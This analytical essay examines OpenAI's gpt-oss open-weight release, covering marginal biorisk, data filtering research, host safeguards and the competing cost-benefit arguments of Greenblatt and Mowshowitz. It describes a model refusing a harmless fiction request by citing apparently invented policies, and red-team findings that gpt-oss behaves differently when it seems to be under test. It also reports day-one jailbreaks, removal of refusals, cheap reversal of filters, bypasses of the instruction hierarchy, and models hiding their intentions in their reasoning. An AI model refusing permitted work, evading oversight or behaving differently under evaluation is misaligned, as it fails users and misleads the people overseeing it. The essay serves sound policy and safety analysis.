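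The four tests in the paper support that only in part. Kimi K2 cut the retrained model's lead on Tacit Knowledge from 7.0 points to 1.1. On Gryphon Free Response, DeepSeek's model was already ahead of gpt-oss. On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, both newcomers scored below DeepSeek's model, so they did not reduce gpt-oss's lead there. The change on Tacit Knowledge also shows how much a marginal comparison depends on timing. The same model would have looked like a bigger step if OpenAI had released it before Kimi K2 came out.

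The comparison also left out how easy each model is to run, and gpt-oss is probably the easiest. Mowshowitz pointed out that Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and the Qwen model has 235 billion, with 22 billion active at a time, while the larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion, with 5 billion active. If Kimi K2 and Qwen were compressed as tightly as OpenAI compressed most of gpt-oss, Kimi K2 would need about seven 80-gigabyte graphics cards and Qwen would need two, while gpt-oss needs one.

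Mowshowitz said it wasn't clear whether this mattered for malicious use. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a seven-figure computing budget and could afford any of these models. The difference would matter more to someone with little money who wanted to keep their questions off other people's servers. That person might use gpt-oss-20b, which runs on many laptops. Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the larger model because it was more capable, so their comparison doesn't show whether the smaller one advanced what people could do on cheap hardware.

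### The two wordings in the model card

OpenAI described the result of its comparison in two ways in the model card. In the introduction, it wrote that on most evaluations at least one existing open model, as published, came near the performance of the fine-tuned gpt-oss. In the chapter on its approach to safety, it wrote that on most evaluations another open model was already "scoring at or near gpt-oss-120b". The second statement apparently refers to the released model rather than the fine-tuned one, because a note just below it says that results describe default performance unless otherwise stated.

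The introduction makes the stronger claim, since a model with extra training and a browser is harder to match, but the evidence for it is weaker. On three of the paper's four tests, a rival was ahead of the released gpt-oss or within 3 points of it. A rival was ahead of the retrained model or about level with it on only two tests. ProtocolQA would be the third, making "most" accurate, if a 4.4-point gap counts as near.

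Both sentences are in an early copy of the card dated 5 August 2025, so OpenAI did not weaken its claim after publication. In another copy with the same date, OpenAI added that it had used jailbreak prompts to get past the Chinese models' refusals, but it left both descriptions of the comparison unchanged. Both were still on OpenAI's safety site in 2026. OpenAI's short web page introducing the card has only the stronger version, so people who read no further saw the claim that the paper's scores support less well.

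### If others will release anyway

People usually answer worries about small steps by saying that one company's restraint changes little, and Mowshowitz conceded much of this. He wrote that if Meta, DeepSeek and the companies behind Qwen and Kimi are going to publish whatever they build, OpenAI's small addition doesn't matter, because it doesn't set off further additions. Anyone who wants new open models to be "no better at all" than existing ones would need to make that a norm.

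In the invented example, the effect of one developer's restraint depends on whether the others follow the rule. If all four developers keep to the 3-point limit and the first decides not to release, the other three reach only 9, and open models stay below the danger line until somebody releases another. But if a rival will publish a model next spring that scores 12, whatever anyone else does, the first developer's restraint achieves nothing after that.

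Two competitive Chinese models came out while OpenAI was still testing its own, which is good evidence that open models would have improved without gpt-oss. But the reply also depends on the assumption that rivals would soon have matched gpt-oss at whatever an attacker most needs, and none of the three had done so on TroubleshootingBench. It depends, too, on a delay being worth little. Wallace and colleagues called for broader investment in technology that makes society more resilient to biological and other threats. If that work is under way, extra months have some value.

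The reply also depends on rivals making their plans independently of OpenAI. If they build on gpt-oss, or feel freer to publish because OpenAI did, some of what they do next is an effect of the release. Greenblatt's estimate of the harm from gpt-oss depended on other developers too. He thought the release would cause more deaths if OpenAI were the only company publishing such models, or if all the others were always at least as careful as OpenAI.

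Every developer can argue that its model is no worse than the open models already available. DeepSeek can point to Alibaba's models, and Alibaba can point to OpenAI's. Each may be right that holding back alone would change little, but their releases together determine how capable open models become.

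## Whether safeguards matter in a model anyone can modify

Even if open models keep getting more capable, their developers might still make each one harder to misuse. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests and removed some hazardous text from its training data. It also said in the model card that companies running the model for others might need to add their own protections.

Anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without a hosting provider. Teaching the model something it never learned may be harder, so filtering the training data is the safeguard most likely to hinder an attacker who controls the model.

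### The day-one jailbreak

Within a day of the release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that gpt-oss was "liberated". Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, described screenshots in which the models gave instructions for making drugs and weapons and for writing malware. The screenshots showed that the models had complied, but not that the instructions would work. Pliny had broken nearly every major OpenAI release of the previous year and a half within hours or days, so gpt-oss was not unusually easy to jailbreak.

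OpenAI had claimed only that gpt-oss resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. In its tests, the larger model avoided unsafe answers between 97.9% and 99.3% of the time, depending on the subject. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, of the University of Chicago's XLab AI security team, spent about 15 hours trying to break the smaller model and judged it exceptionally robust to jailbreaks that use only prompts. These findings are compatible with Pliny's success, because an expert can keep trying until something works, and nobody can ban a person who runs the model at home.

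OpenAI's worst-case study assumed that attackers could remove the model's refusals, so the jailbreak did not refute it. Wallace and colleagues had already removed them, bringing refusal rates close to 0%, and then measured what the model could do. Challenging their conclusion would require showing that gpt-oss was more capable than their retrained versions, and getting the published model to answer a forbidden question doesn't show that.

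### What refusals still do

Refusals matter most where users can't change the model. A company that offers a chatbot built on gpt-oss controls its copy, so its customers face much the same obstacles as users of a closed model. OpenAI also pointed out that developers can fine-tune the model to resist the jailbreaks it encounters.

But gpt-oss was worse than o4-mini at putting a host's instructions above a user's. When users tried to extract the host's hidden instructions, the larger model protected them 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini. When users tried to make it say a phrase that the host had forbidden, it refused 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI acknowledged that a developer might therefore be less able to use such instructions to prevent jailbreaks than OpenAI was with o4-mini.

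Refusals do little to stop people who run the model themselves, even those who don't know how to retrain it. Kim (2026) pointed out in *The Open-Weight Problem*, a biosecurity explainer for people in policy, that they can download a version from which someone else has already removed the refusals.

Some honest users found gpt-oss too cautious. Roe and colleagues reported hostility from the open-source community, where people felt that the models were too safe to be useful or that safety training had damaged their performance. In a Hugging Face thread titled *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens*, a user complained that the larger model refused a harmless request to write a long piece of fiction in one go. The model cited OpenAI policies against long outputs, which it may have invented. When the user reworded the request, it occasionally agreed and wrote decent prose.

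These complaints don't show how common needless refusals were. OpenAI's tests of forbidden content don't either, since they only checked that the model produced nothing unsafe, so a needless refusal passed. If needless refusals were widespread, they may have weakened the safeguard by giving ordinary users a reason to switch to a version with no refusals.

### What OpenAI filtered from the training data

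OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for hazardous text and halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still matched o4-mini on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues wrote that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

Casper and colleagues cited this result when they wrote that filtering had been ineffective in gpt-oss, though it had worked in other models. Their claim goes somewhat further than the evidence, since o4-mini's training data may have gone through the same filter for hazardous text.

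Ryan Greenblatt couldn't tell whether the filtering had done anything. He would have hoped for it to remove enough virology to substantially lower the model's score on virology troubleshooting, but he saw no such drop. He guessed that the filtering did very little, though he gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect.

One result does look like what a working filter would produce. On *Gryphon Free Response*, the test closest to hazardous material, gpt-oss without refusals or a browser scored lower than all three Chinese models, and more than ten points lower than two of them. It scored about the same as those two on the Tacit Knowledge test. But gpt-oss is smaller and knows fewer facts in general, which could also explain the gap.

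A commenter replying to Greenblatt was glad that OpenAI had filtered its data but complained that the company had disclosed too little for anyone to judge the result. OpenAI did not report how much text it removed, how much effort it put in or how sophisticated the filter was, and the commenter thought it could have shared far more without giving away trade secrets. The commenter also found it interesting that OpenAI was using the same filter a year later.

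### Deep Ignorance

The obvious way to find out what a filter does is to train the same model twice, with and without it. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published such an experiment in the same month as gpt-oss. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. (Both lead authors also worked on the later survey that called OpenAI's filter ineffective.)

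They first had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. Any training document with at least two of the terms counted as suspicious. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the suspicious documents and put the harmless ones back. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted everything suspicious, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, knowing that this would remove a lot of harmless text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

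The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions related to biological threats, they scored no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtering withstood 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards added after training. Honest developers can undo a safeguard by accident when they fine-tune a model on unrelated text, but doing so did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

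The filter did not help when the researchers supplied the information with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from doing this. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

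This weakness applies to gpt-oss, which OpenAI had trained to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues replied that the model adds little if people can easily find the dangerous information by searching for it themselves. That is a fair answer for isolated facts, but it is less convincing for a model that can combine what it finds and explain it to a beginner.

### How cheaply fine-tuning undoes a filter

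O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 300 million tokens is not very much, since an attacker who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for several thousand. They expected attackers to have more trouble getting good training data, because their own harmless stand-in data and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. They based this on the cost of renting hardware for one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, about $50. Those runs did not fully undo the filter's effects, so full recovery might cost more, but even a hundred times as much would be a tiny part of the seven-figure budget that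 OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models that predict protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the ability. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already reported that fine-tuning might bring back harmful abilities that filtering had removed from biological models.

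Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked for a stronger way to keep knowledge out of a model by removing individual words and phrases from its training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous biology, because small models learn enough of it to measure. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

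Fine-tuning still restored the knowledge in both cases. Rathi and Radford compared the effort required with that of undoing unlearning, in which developers try to erase knowledge from a finished model. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens if words and phrases had been removed from the training data, but only 1.5 times as many if whole documents had been removed. That is a poor sign for gpt-oss, since OpenAI seems to have filtered out whole documents.

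In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed for fine-tuning before the model could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

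| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Words and phrases filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The numbers are in millions of tokens. Suppression was much harder to undo in larger models, while filtering documents alone was not. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's original training data.

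These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The two experiments measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. A model can probably get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its style and vocabulary, long before it can answer hard factual questions.

It is therefore reasonable to expect a good filter to make an attacker's work harder, mostly because they have to find the right data, but not to rely on it to stop a well-funded group. It is uncertain how far this applies to gpt-oss, which has about 17 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. OpenAI also did not try the most direct test, which would have been to add the filtered documents back.

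### What hosts can add

A company that runs gpt-oss for other people can check the model's inputs and outputs and read its reasoning. OpenAI avoided training the reasoning to look acceptable, because its earlier research had found that models trained this way can learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving. As a result, the reasoning can contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies, so OpenAI advised developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

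Hosts can do this kind of checking with gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy they write themselves, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). ROOST's *Open collaboration in action* reported that gpt-oss-safeguard soon had more than 40,000 downloads a month. Casper and colleagues reported over 3 million a month for the larger gpt-oss model. The difference doesn't show how many hosts leave the model unprotected, because they can choose among several other safety classifiers.

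Such controls can protect a public service well, but anyone who has the weights can leave them out. The controls also move the work, and perhaps the legal liability, from OpenAI to the companies that use its model. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, expected those companies to face more questions about liability for harm.

### The red-teaming challenge

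On the day of the release, OpenAI also announced a $500,000 competition to find new problems in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), each entrant could report up to five issues by 26 August. Judges from OpenAI and other laboratories scored the issues on how severe and widespread the harm could be, how new the finding was and whether others could reproduce it.

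OpenAI mainly wanted the competition to find ways the model itself might misbehave, such as deceiving users, cheating on a task for a high score, leaking data or acting differently when it seems to be under test. The competition therefore did little to check the worst-case study, which was about misuse. Weedon praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders but noted that the competition did not emphasise familiar harms such as misinformation and child sexual abuse material.

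OpenAI's red-teaming challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) from MCML, a German machine-learning centre. MCML was reporting the success of a team that studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning. Holistic AI (2025), which won one of the ten $50,000 prizes with University College London, compared tests of the model alone with tests of a whole agent system built around it. It said that testing the whole system exposed vulnerabilities nobody could have found before. If so, hosts need to test their own products even when OpenAI has tested the model.

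Nils Durner's entry, described in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, received an honourable mention for showing that the model behaved inconsistently when it seemed to be under evaluation, which could make safety tests less reliable. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, another post by Durner, describes the closing workshop, where fifteen teams presented their work. In Durner's favourite project, the team found a way around the model's ranking of instructions and examined the model's internal activity to explain why the method worked. The same weakness affected o4-mini.

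OpenAI could fix that weakness in o4-mini because the model ran on its own servers. To fix gpt-oss, it would have had to publish new weights and persuade people to switch to them. It could still use the findings to test future models, and hosts could use them to improve their own checks. Weedon wanted the company to report which findings led to changes and which it only documented.

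## Whether the release did more good than harm

Attackers can strip most of the safeguards out of gpt-oss, so the case for publishing it depends on whether its benefits outweighed the danger that remained. Ryan Greenblatt and Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about this within days of the release. Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but tentatively supported it. Mowshowitz thought it was a mistake even if nobody ever misused the models, because it would help Chinese companies catch up with American ones.

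Greenblatt's figure of 2,000 deaths "in expectation" is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, not a prediction that 2,000 people would die. If all the danger came from a pandemic that killed 30 million people, an expected toll of 2,000 would mean a chance of about 1 in 15,000 that the release caused one, and by far the most likely outcome would be no deaths.

### Greenblatt's argument

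Greenblatt (2025) set out his position in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, two months before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Anthropic had just released Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt asked what would happen if someone published the weights of a model like that.

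He estimated that making such models openly available would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards. Most of the expected deaths came from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he said had killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. The estimate depended heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. It could also rise sharply if a few well-publicised attacks inspired imitators, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States.

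On these numbers alone, Greenblatt would have considered publication harmful. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model as a hosted service, and he doubted that it would.

But he was more worried about a later danger, that AI systems able to do all human intellectual work would escape human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed, by takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20%. He thought open models could reduce this danger in two ways:

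- Safety researchers outside the AI companies could fine-tune the models however they liked, work with versions that never refuse, and study what happens inside them.
- The public would become more aware of what AI can do and of its risks. Greenblatt thought this would also help against other threats, such as a group of people using AI to stage a coup.

He concluded that these benefits probably outweighed the deaths. He did not fully justify this, and wrote that it depended on hard questions about the value of a little more safety research and public awareness.

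In August, Greenblatt applied the same reasoning to gpt-oss. He added that Redwood Research, where he works, would probably find the model useful, and that similar organisations should be able to do better research with it. His work there puts him in a good position to judge the model's value to researchers, though Redwood also stood to benefit from the release.

### The arithmetic

Greenblatt did not publish the calculations behind his estimates, so the ones below are reconstructed from the figures he gave and might differ from his.

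If open models raise the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 0.1 percentage points, the expected toll is

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

That is less than a third of his estimate. To reach 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. He seems to have assumed some of both, since he wrote "somewhat more than 0.1%" and described pandemic deaths as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the expected total.

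Getting from 100,000 deaths a year to 2,000 for gpt-oss takes more guesswork. Greenblatt's 25% chance that the model was High in biology, a level close to the one he had written about in June, would reduce the figure to 25,000. Most of the remaining gap, a factor of about 12, presumably reflects the other open models an attacker could use instead, since he said the toll would be higher if OpenAI were the only company publishing such models. He did not say how many years the 2,000 deaths covered.

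Vasco Grilo, commenting on the June post, compared the estimate with the historical record. Based on the average death rate since 1900, Grilo expected epidemics and pandemics to kill about 2.36 million people a year, so another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of 4.24%. Grilo had little idea whether that was too low or too high. Greenblatt replied that more formal models using expert surveys existed but were not yet public. On Grilo's baseline, 2,000 deaths would be an increase of less than 0.1%.

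On the other side of the comparison, 20% of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths from advanced AI. To offset 2,000 deaths, the release would have to reduce that number by

2,000 / 1,600,000,000 = 1/800,000.

In other words, gpt-oss would only need to lower the expected share of humanity killed from 20% to 19.999975%. The next table shows how the required reduction changes for people less worried about AI than Greenblatt.

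| Expected share of humanity killed by AI | Expected deaths | Reduction that offsets 2,000 deaths | Reduction that offsets 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt) | 1.6 billion | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 80 |

For someone who thinks the danger is 200 times smaller than Greenblatt does, gpt-oss would still have to reduce it by only one part in 4,000 to do more good than harm. The argument is harder to make for models that clearly cross the biology threshold. At the lowest level of worry in the table, publishing them would have to reduce the danger by more than 1% to offset each year of bioterrorism deaths.

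### What the sums leave out

Nobody could measure a change of one part in 800,000 in the chance of a takeover, and an increase of that size would double the expected death toll instead of cancelling it. So the result depends almost entirely on whether gpt-oss made advanced AI safer or more dangerous, and very little on whether bioterrorists would use it to kill 500 people or 5,000.

Greenblatt recognised that the effect could be good or bad. Open models also help researchers outside the big companies advance general AI capabilities, which he thought was probably bad on balance. More speculatively, he suggested that open models might slow progress by reducing the revenue of the largest AI companies.

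The calculations also compare the release with doing nothing, but OpenAI had other options. For example, it could have given the weights to selected safety researchers under contract and kept much of the research benefit with less risk of misuse. Greenblatt conceded that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. He also thought the deaths would probably not be worth accepting if governments and companies were going to handle future risks competently, but he did not expect them to.

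Another objection is that the people who might die in a pandemic had no say in OpenAI's decision, and most of them will never use the model. Greenblatt wrote that publishing a model with a reasonable chance of being above the biology threshold would be "a unilateral and aggressive action", unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision. Given his own estimate of that chance for gpt-oss, OpenAI's decision arguably fit that description. His support for the release was weak and reluctant because of the deaths it could cause, and in June he had called releases of this kind "a large tax in blood".

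Some people will also distrust any argument that multiplies a huge number of deaths by a tiny change in probability that nobody can check. They can set the takeover risk aside and still make some case for gpt-oss. At Greenblatt's values for a life, 2,000 expected deaths come to between $2 billion and $20 billion. To outweigh them, publishing the weights would have to add that much more to the economy than a hosted version would have, for example by letting hospitals process records on their own machines. That is still a large amount for a model with so many competitors, but it is a fiftieth of what Greenblatt had considered implausible in June.

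### Mowshowitz's argument

Mowshowitz described misuse as "very much a real tail risk", but considered the help to China the main practical harm of the release. He pointed out that OpenAI's model card did not mention this danger.

He starts by arguing that gpt-oss helps rivals in ways a closed model does not. gpt-oss writes out its reasoning in full, is cheap to run, and is freely licensed. A company that wants to teach its own model to reason can have gpt-oss work through millions of problems and train on the results. It can also build directly on the published weights, or study them for clues to how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI had published a guide to fine-tuning gpt-oss.

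Mowshowitz wrote that it would be "highly unsurprising" to see the following sequence:

1. OpenAI releases gpt-oss.
2. Chinese companies rush to distil it, build on it, combine it with their own models and work out much of what OpenAI did, and a flood of new models follows within months.
3. The gap between Chinese and American models narrows.
4. People cite the new models as evidence that China is catching up and that American export controls on chips have failed.

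He also blamed everyone who had urged OpenAI to release open models so that America would lead in them. He thought they were making it easier for China to follow.

He thought the best objection was that nobody would use gpt-oss if it was not good enough. He worried that the model might be strong enough at reasoning to be worth distilling but too weak elsewhere to find much ordinary use, in which case China would get most of the benefit.

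A commenter who had tried both versions of gpt-oss thought even this was too generous to the model. The commenter said Alibaba's Qwen team already had an open model that matched gpt-oss on the tests where gpt-oss did well and was much better at everything else. The team also had its own established methods for distillation and reinforcement learning, so the commenter saw little reason for it to want the output of a model that made so many mistakes, and expected the same of DeepSeek and others.

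The commenter also found errors in the AI-written analyses that Mowshowitz had quoted. OpenAI's o3-Pro had predicted that gpt-oss would bring Chinese models level with GPT-4 six to nine months sooner, but Chinese models had already reached that level in 2024. Mowshowitz replied that he had noticed most of the errors. He took the analyses to mean only that the importance of gpt-oss would depend on whether it improved on existing open models.

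Greenblatt and Mowshowitz disagreed less about principle than their verdicts suggest. Greenblatt had also written that a release is bad if it reveals important technical advances that the main competitors don't already know. He thought this was usually not the deciding factor, because most AI companies leak so much anyway. Both would therefore want to know what Chinese developers learned from gpt-oss that they could not have learned elsewhere.

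### Distillation into Chinese models

At least one large Chinese company did openly what Mowshowitz had predicted. In January 2026, Yan, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud described in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* how they had used gpt-oss-120b to train a Qwen model with four billion parameters.

Yan and colleagues had gpt-oss answer problems in mathematics, science and programming. They trained a small "student" model first on predictable answers and then on more varied ones. They prioritized answers to which gpt-oss assigned a high probability and the student a low one, since the student could learn the most from these. Finally, they cut off some of the student's own answers partway through and had gpt-oss complete them, so that the student also learned to continue from its own work.

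After training on 448,000 examples, the small model scored 83.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which gpt-oss-120b had scored 92.5%. It beat some models several times its size. Yan and colleagues published the model and the training data, so other developers can train on gpt-oss's reasoning without running gpt-oss.

The commenter was therefore wrong to think Alibaba would have no use for gpt-oss, though Alibaba may not have needed it. Yan and colleagues presented their choice of teacher partly as a demonstration that their method works across model families. They also produced a small model that is good for its size, whereas Mowshowitz worried that the best Chinese models would catch up with the best American ones.

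Other researchers used gpt-oss in similar ways. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the standard teacher for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, but also tested DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model as teachers. So gpt-oss was an attractive choice, but researchers also had Chinese alternatives.

Even a small amount of distillation can improve a weak model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a small, older Qwen model on about 1,000 answers from gpt-oss-120b raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 32.6% to about 40%. The paper tests methods for identifying which model another was distilled from, using gpt-oss as a known source. Such methods could help in judging Mowshowitz's forecast, because companies that distil gpt-oss don't have to disclose it, so the published cases are only a minimum.

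The gpt-oss licence permits all of this, unlike the disputed practice of copying closed models through their paid services. That practice is older than gpt-oss. In November 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples distilled from OpenAI's closed o1 was very good at difficult mathematics. They described distillation as widespread but often undisclosed.

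Their work weakens Mowshowitz's case somewhat, because it shows that rivals could already learn from OpenAI's models without having the weights. But OpenAI can ban accounts that appear to be copying a closed model, which it cannot do with gpt-oss.

### What rivals learned from the design

The clearest case of a Chinese company adopting something from gpt-oss concerns a small part of its architecture called an attention sink.

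When a language model processes a token, it decides how much attention to pay to each of the tokens before it. In the standard design these shares must add up to 1, so the model has to distribute its attention even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. The sink removes this constraint by adding a term to the denominator:

share for token j = exp(a_j) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(a_k)),

where a_j is a score for how relevant token j is, the sum runs over all the tokens the model can see, and s is a number learned in training. Suppose there are two earlier tokens, both with a score of 0. Without a sink, each gets half of the attention. With s = 2, each gets about 11%, and the rest goes to no token at all.

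Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, used this in MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. In most of its layers, the model can look back only 128 tokens, which makes long texts much cheaper to process but usually costs some accuracy. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's sink "follows the design used in gpt-oss". The company had compared several designs in a smaller test model:

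| Design of the test model | MMLU (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers see the whole text | 57.3 | 54.7 | 9.5 |
| Most layers see 128 tokens, no sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 8.9 |
| Most layers see 128 tokens, with sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 10.3 |

With the sink, the design that needed less compute did slightly better than the one that needed more. Xiaomi used the sink by default in its later experiments, and MiMo-V2-Flash quickly became popular.

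DeepSeek also adopted the sink and, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), credited the idea to OpenAI's model card and an earlier academic paper. The sink was a minor detail in *DeepSeek-V4*, and DeepSeek attributed the model's efficiency mainly to its own new ways of compressing long texts. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tested a sink like the one in gpt-oss for *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), found no consistent improvement and left it out.

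The gpt-oss release helped at least one strong competitor, but with an idea that was already largely public. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) recounts that researchers had described attention sinks in 2023 and that others had proposed adding a fixed constant to the softmax denominator. OpenAI replaced the constant with a learned number. Xiaomi and DeepSeek both credited the model card, so OpenAI would have passed on the same idea if it had published the card without the weights.

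Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's real advantage lay in its data and training techniques, and he quoted an engineer who said gpt-oss was probably the most standard model of its type ever made. A rival can copy the model's reasoning style by distilling it, but cannot tell from the weights what data or rewards produced that style. Neither Xiaomi nor DeepSeek credited gpt-oss with teaching them how OpenAI trains its models.

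### Whether the gap narrowed because of gpt-oss

Many new Chinese models appeared in the months after August 2025, as Mowshowitz had predicted, but many had also appeared in the months before.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025, about a week before OpenAI released gpt-oss. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. The best Chinese open model had passed the best American one in December 2024 on a leaderboard where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

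Of the new fine-tuned and adapted models that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026, 69% were built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, rather than on gpt-oss or other open models. Chinese developers therefore had a popular domestic model to build on.

Nathan Lambert, whom Willison (2025) quoted that November, gave another explanation for the rapid progress. He wrote that some of the Chinese companies now releasing top models had started only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to roughly match the best open models. If R1's success in January 2025 prompted them to start, most of those six months had passed before gpt-oss was available.

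DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that the strongest version of V4 was three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning. That gap is small, but nobody knows how large it would have been without gpt-oss. gpt-oss was one model that OpenAI built largely from published ideas, so it probably did little to narrow the gap. The last step in Mowshowitz's sequence is an even weaker test of the release's effect, because people had been saying since R1 that China was catching up and that export controls were failing.

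Mowshowitz was also too pessimistic about ordinary use when he wrote that it was unclear what gpt-oss would be good for "other than distillation into Chinese models". By 23 May 2026, the larger model had 37.8 million downloads and the smaller one 68.3 million, making each the most downloaded model of its size in Lambert and Brand's data. The next most downloaded model in the larger one's size class had 6.1 million. Automated systems inflate such counts, and a company that downloads a model once may use it heavily or not at all, but a lead this large suggests that many people found a use for gpt-oss. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* took the strength of gpt-oss as a sign that the United States could again have the smartest open models in 2026, even if Chinese models remained more widely used.

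Mowshowitz said he would love to be wrong, and asked readers how they would change their minds if his forecast came true. The evidence so far supports a modest version of his forecast. Chinese developers used gpt-oss and learned a little from it, but they were already catching up before its release and had other models to learn from.

### What safety researchers did with the weights

Greenblatt counted only the deaths that gpt-oss would add to those from other open models, so a fair comparison would limit his main benefit, safety research, to work that people could not have done with those models. If gpt-oss adds little danger because Qwen and DeepSeek already exist, it also adds little to research that could use those models.

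Researchers used the gpt-oss weights. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read. The researchers added small trainable controls to the models' attention to adjust how much one kind of text can influence another, and found that these made the models more robust. This requires access to a model's weights, which a company's website doesn't provide. But gpt-oss was not essential. The basic method works on models without an attention sink, and the researchers had to extend it to fit gpt-oss, which has one.

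*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) looked for ways to train models with rewards that people can interpret. It fine-tuned gpt-oss and a Qwen model, then checked each for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), discrimination, and loss of general ability. Using two unrelated models makes a result more convincing, so gpt-oss contributed something, but the study could have used a different second model. Training gpt-oss also took extra work, because the researchers first had to convert its compressed weights to a more precise format.

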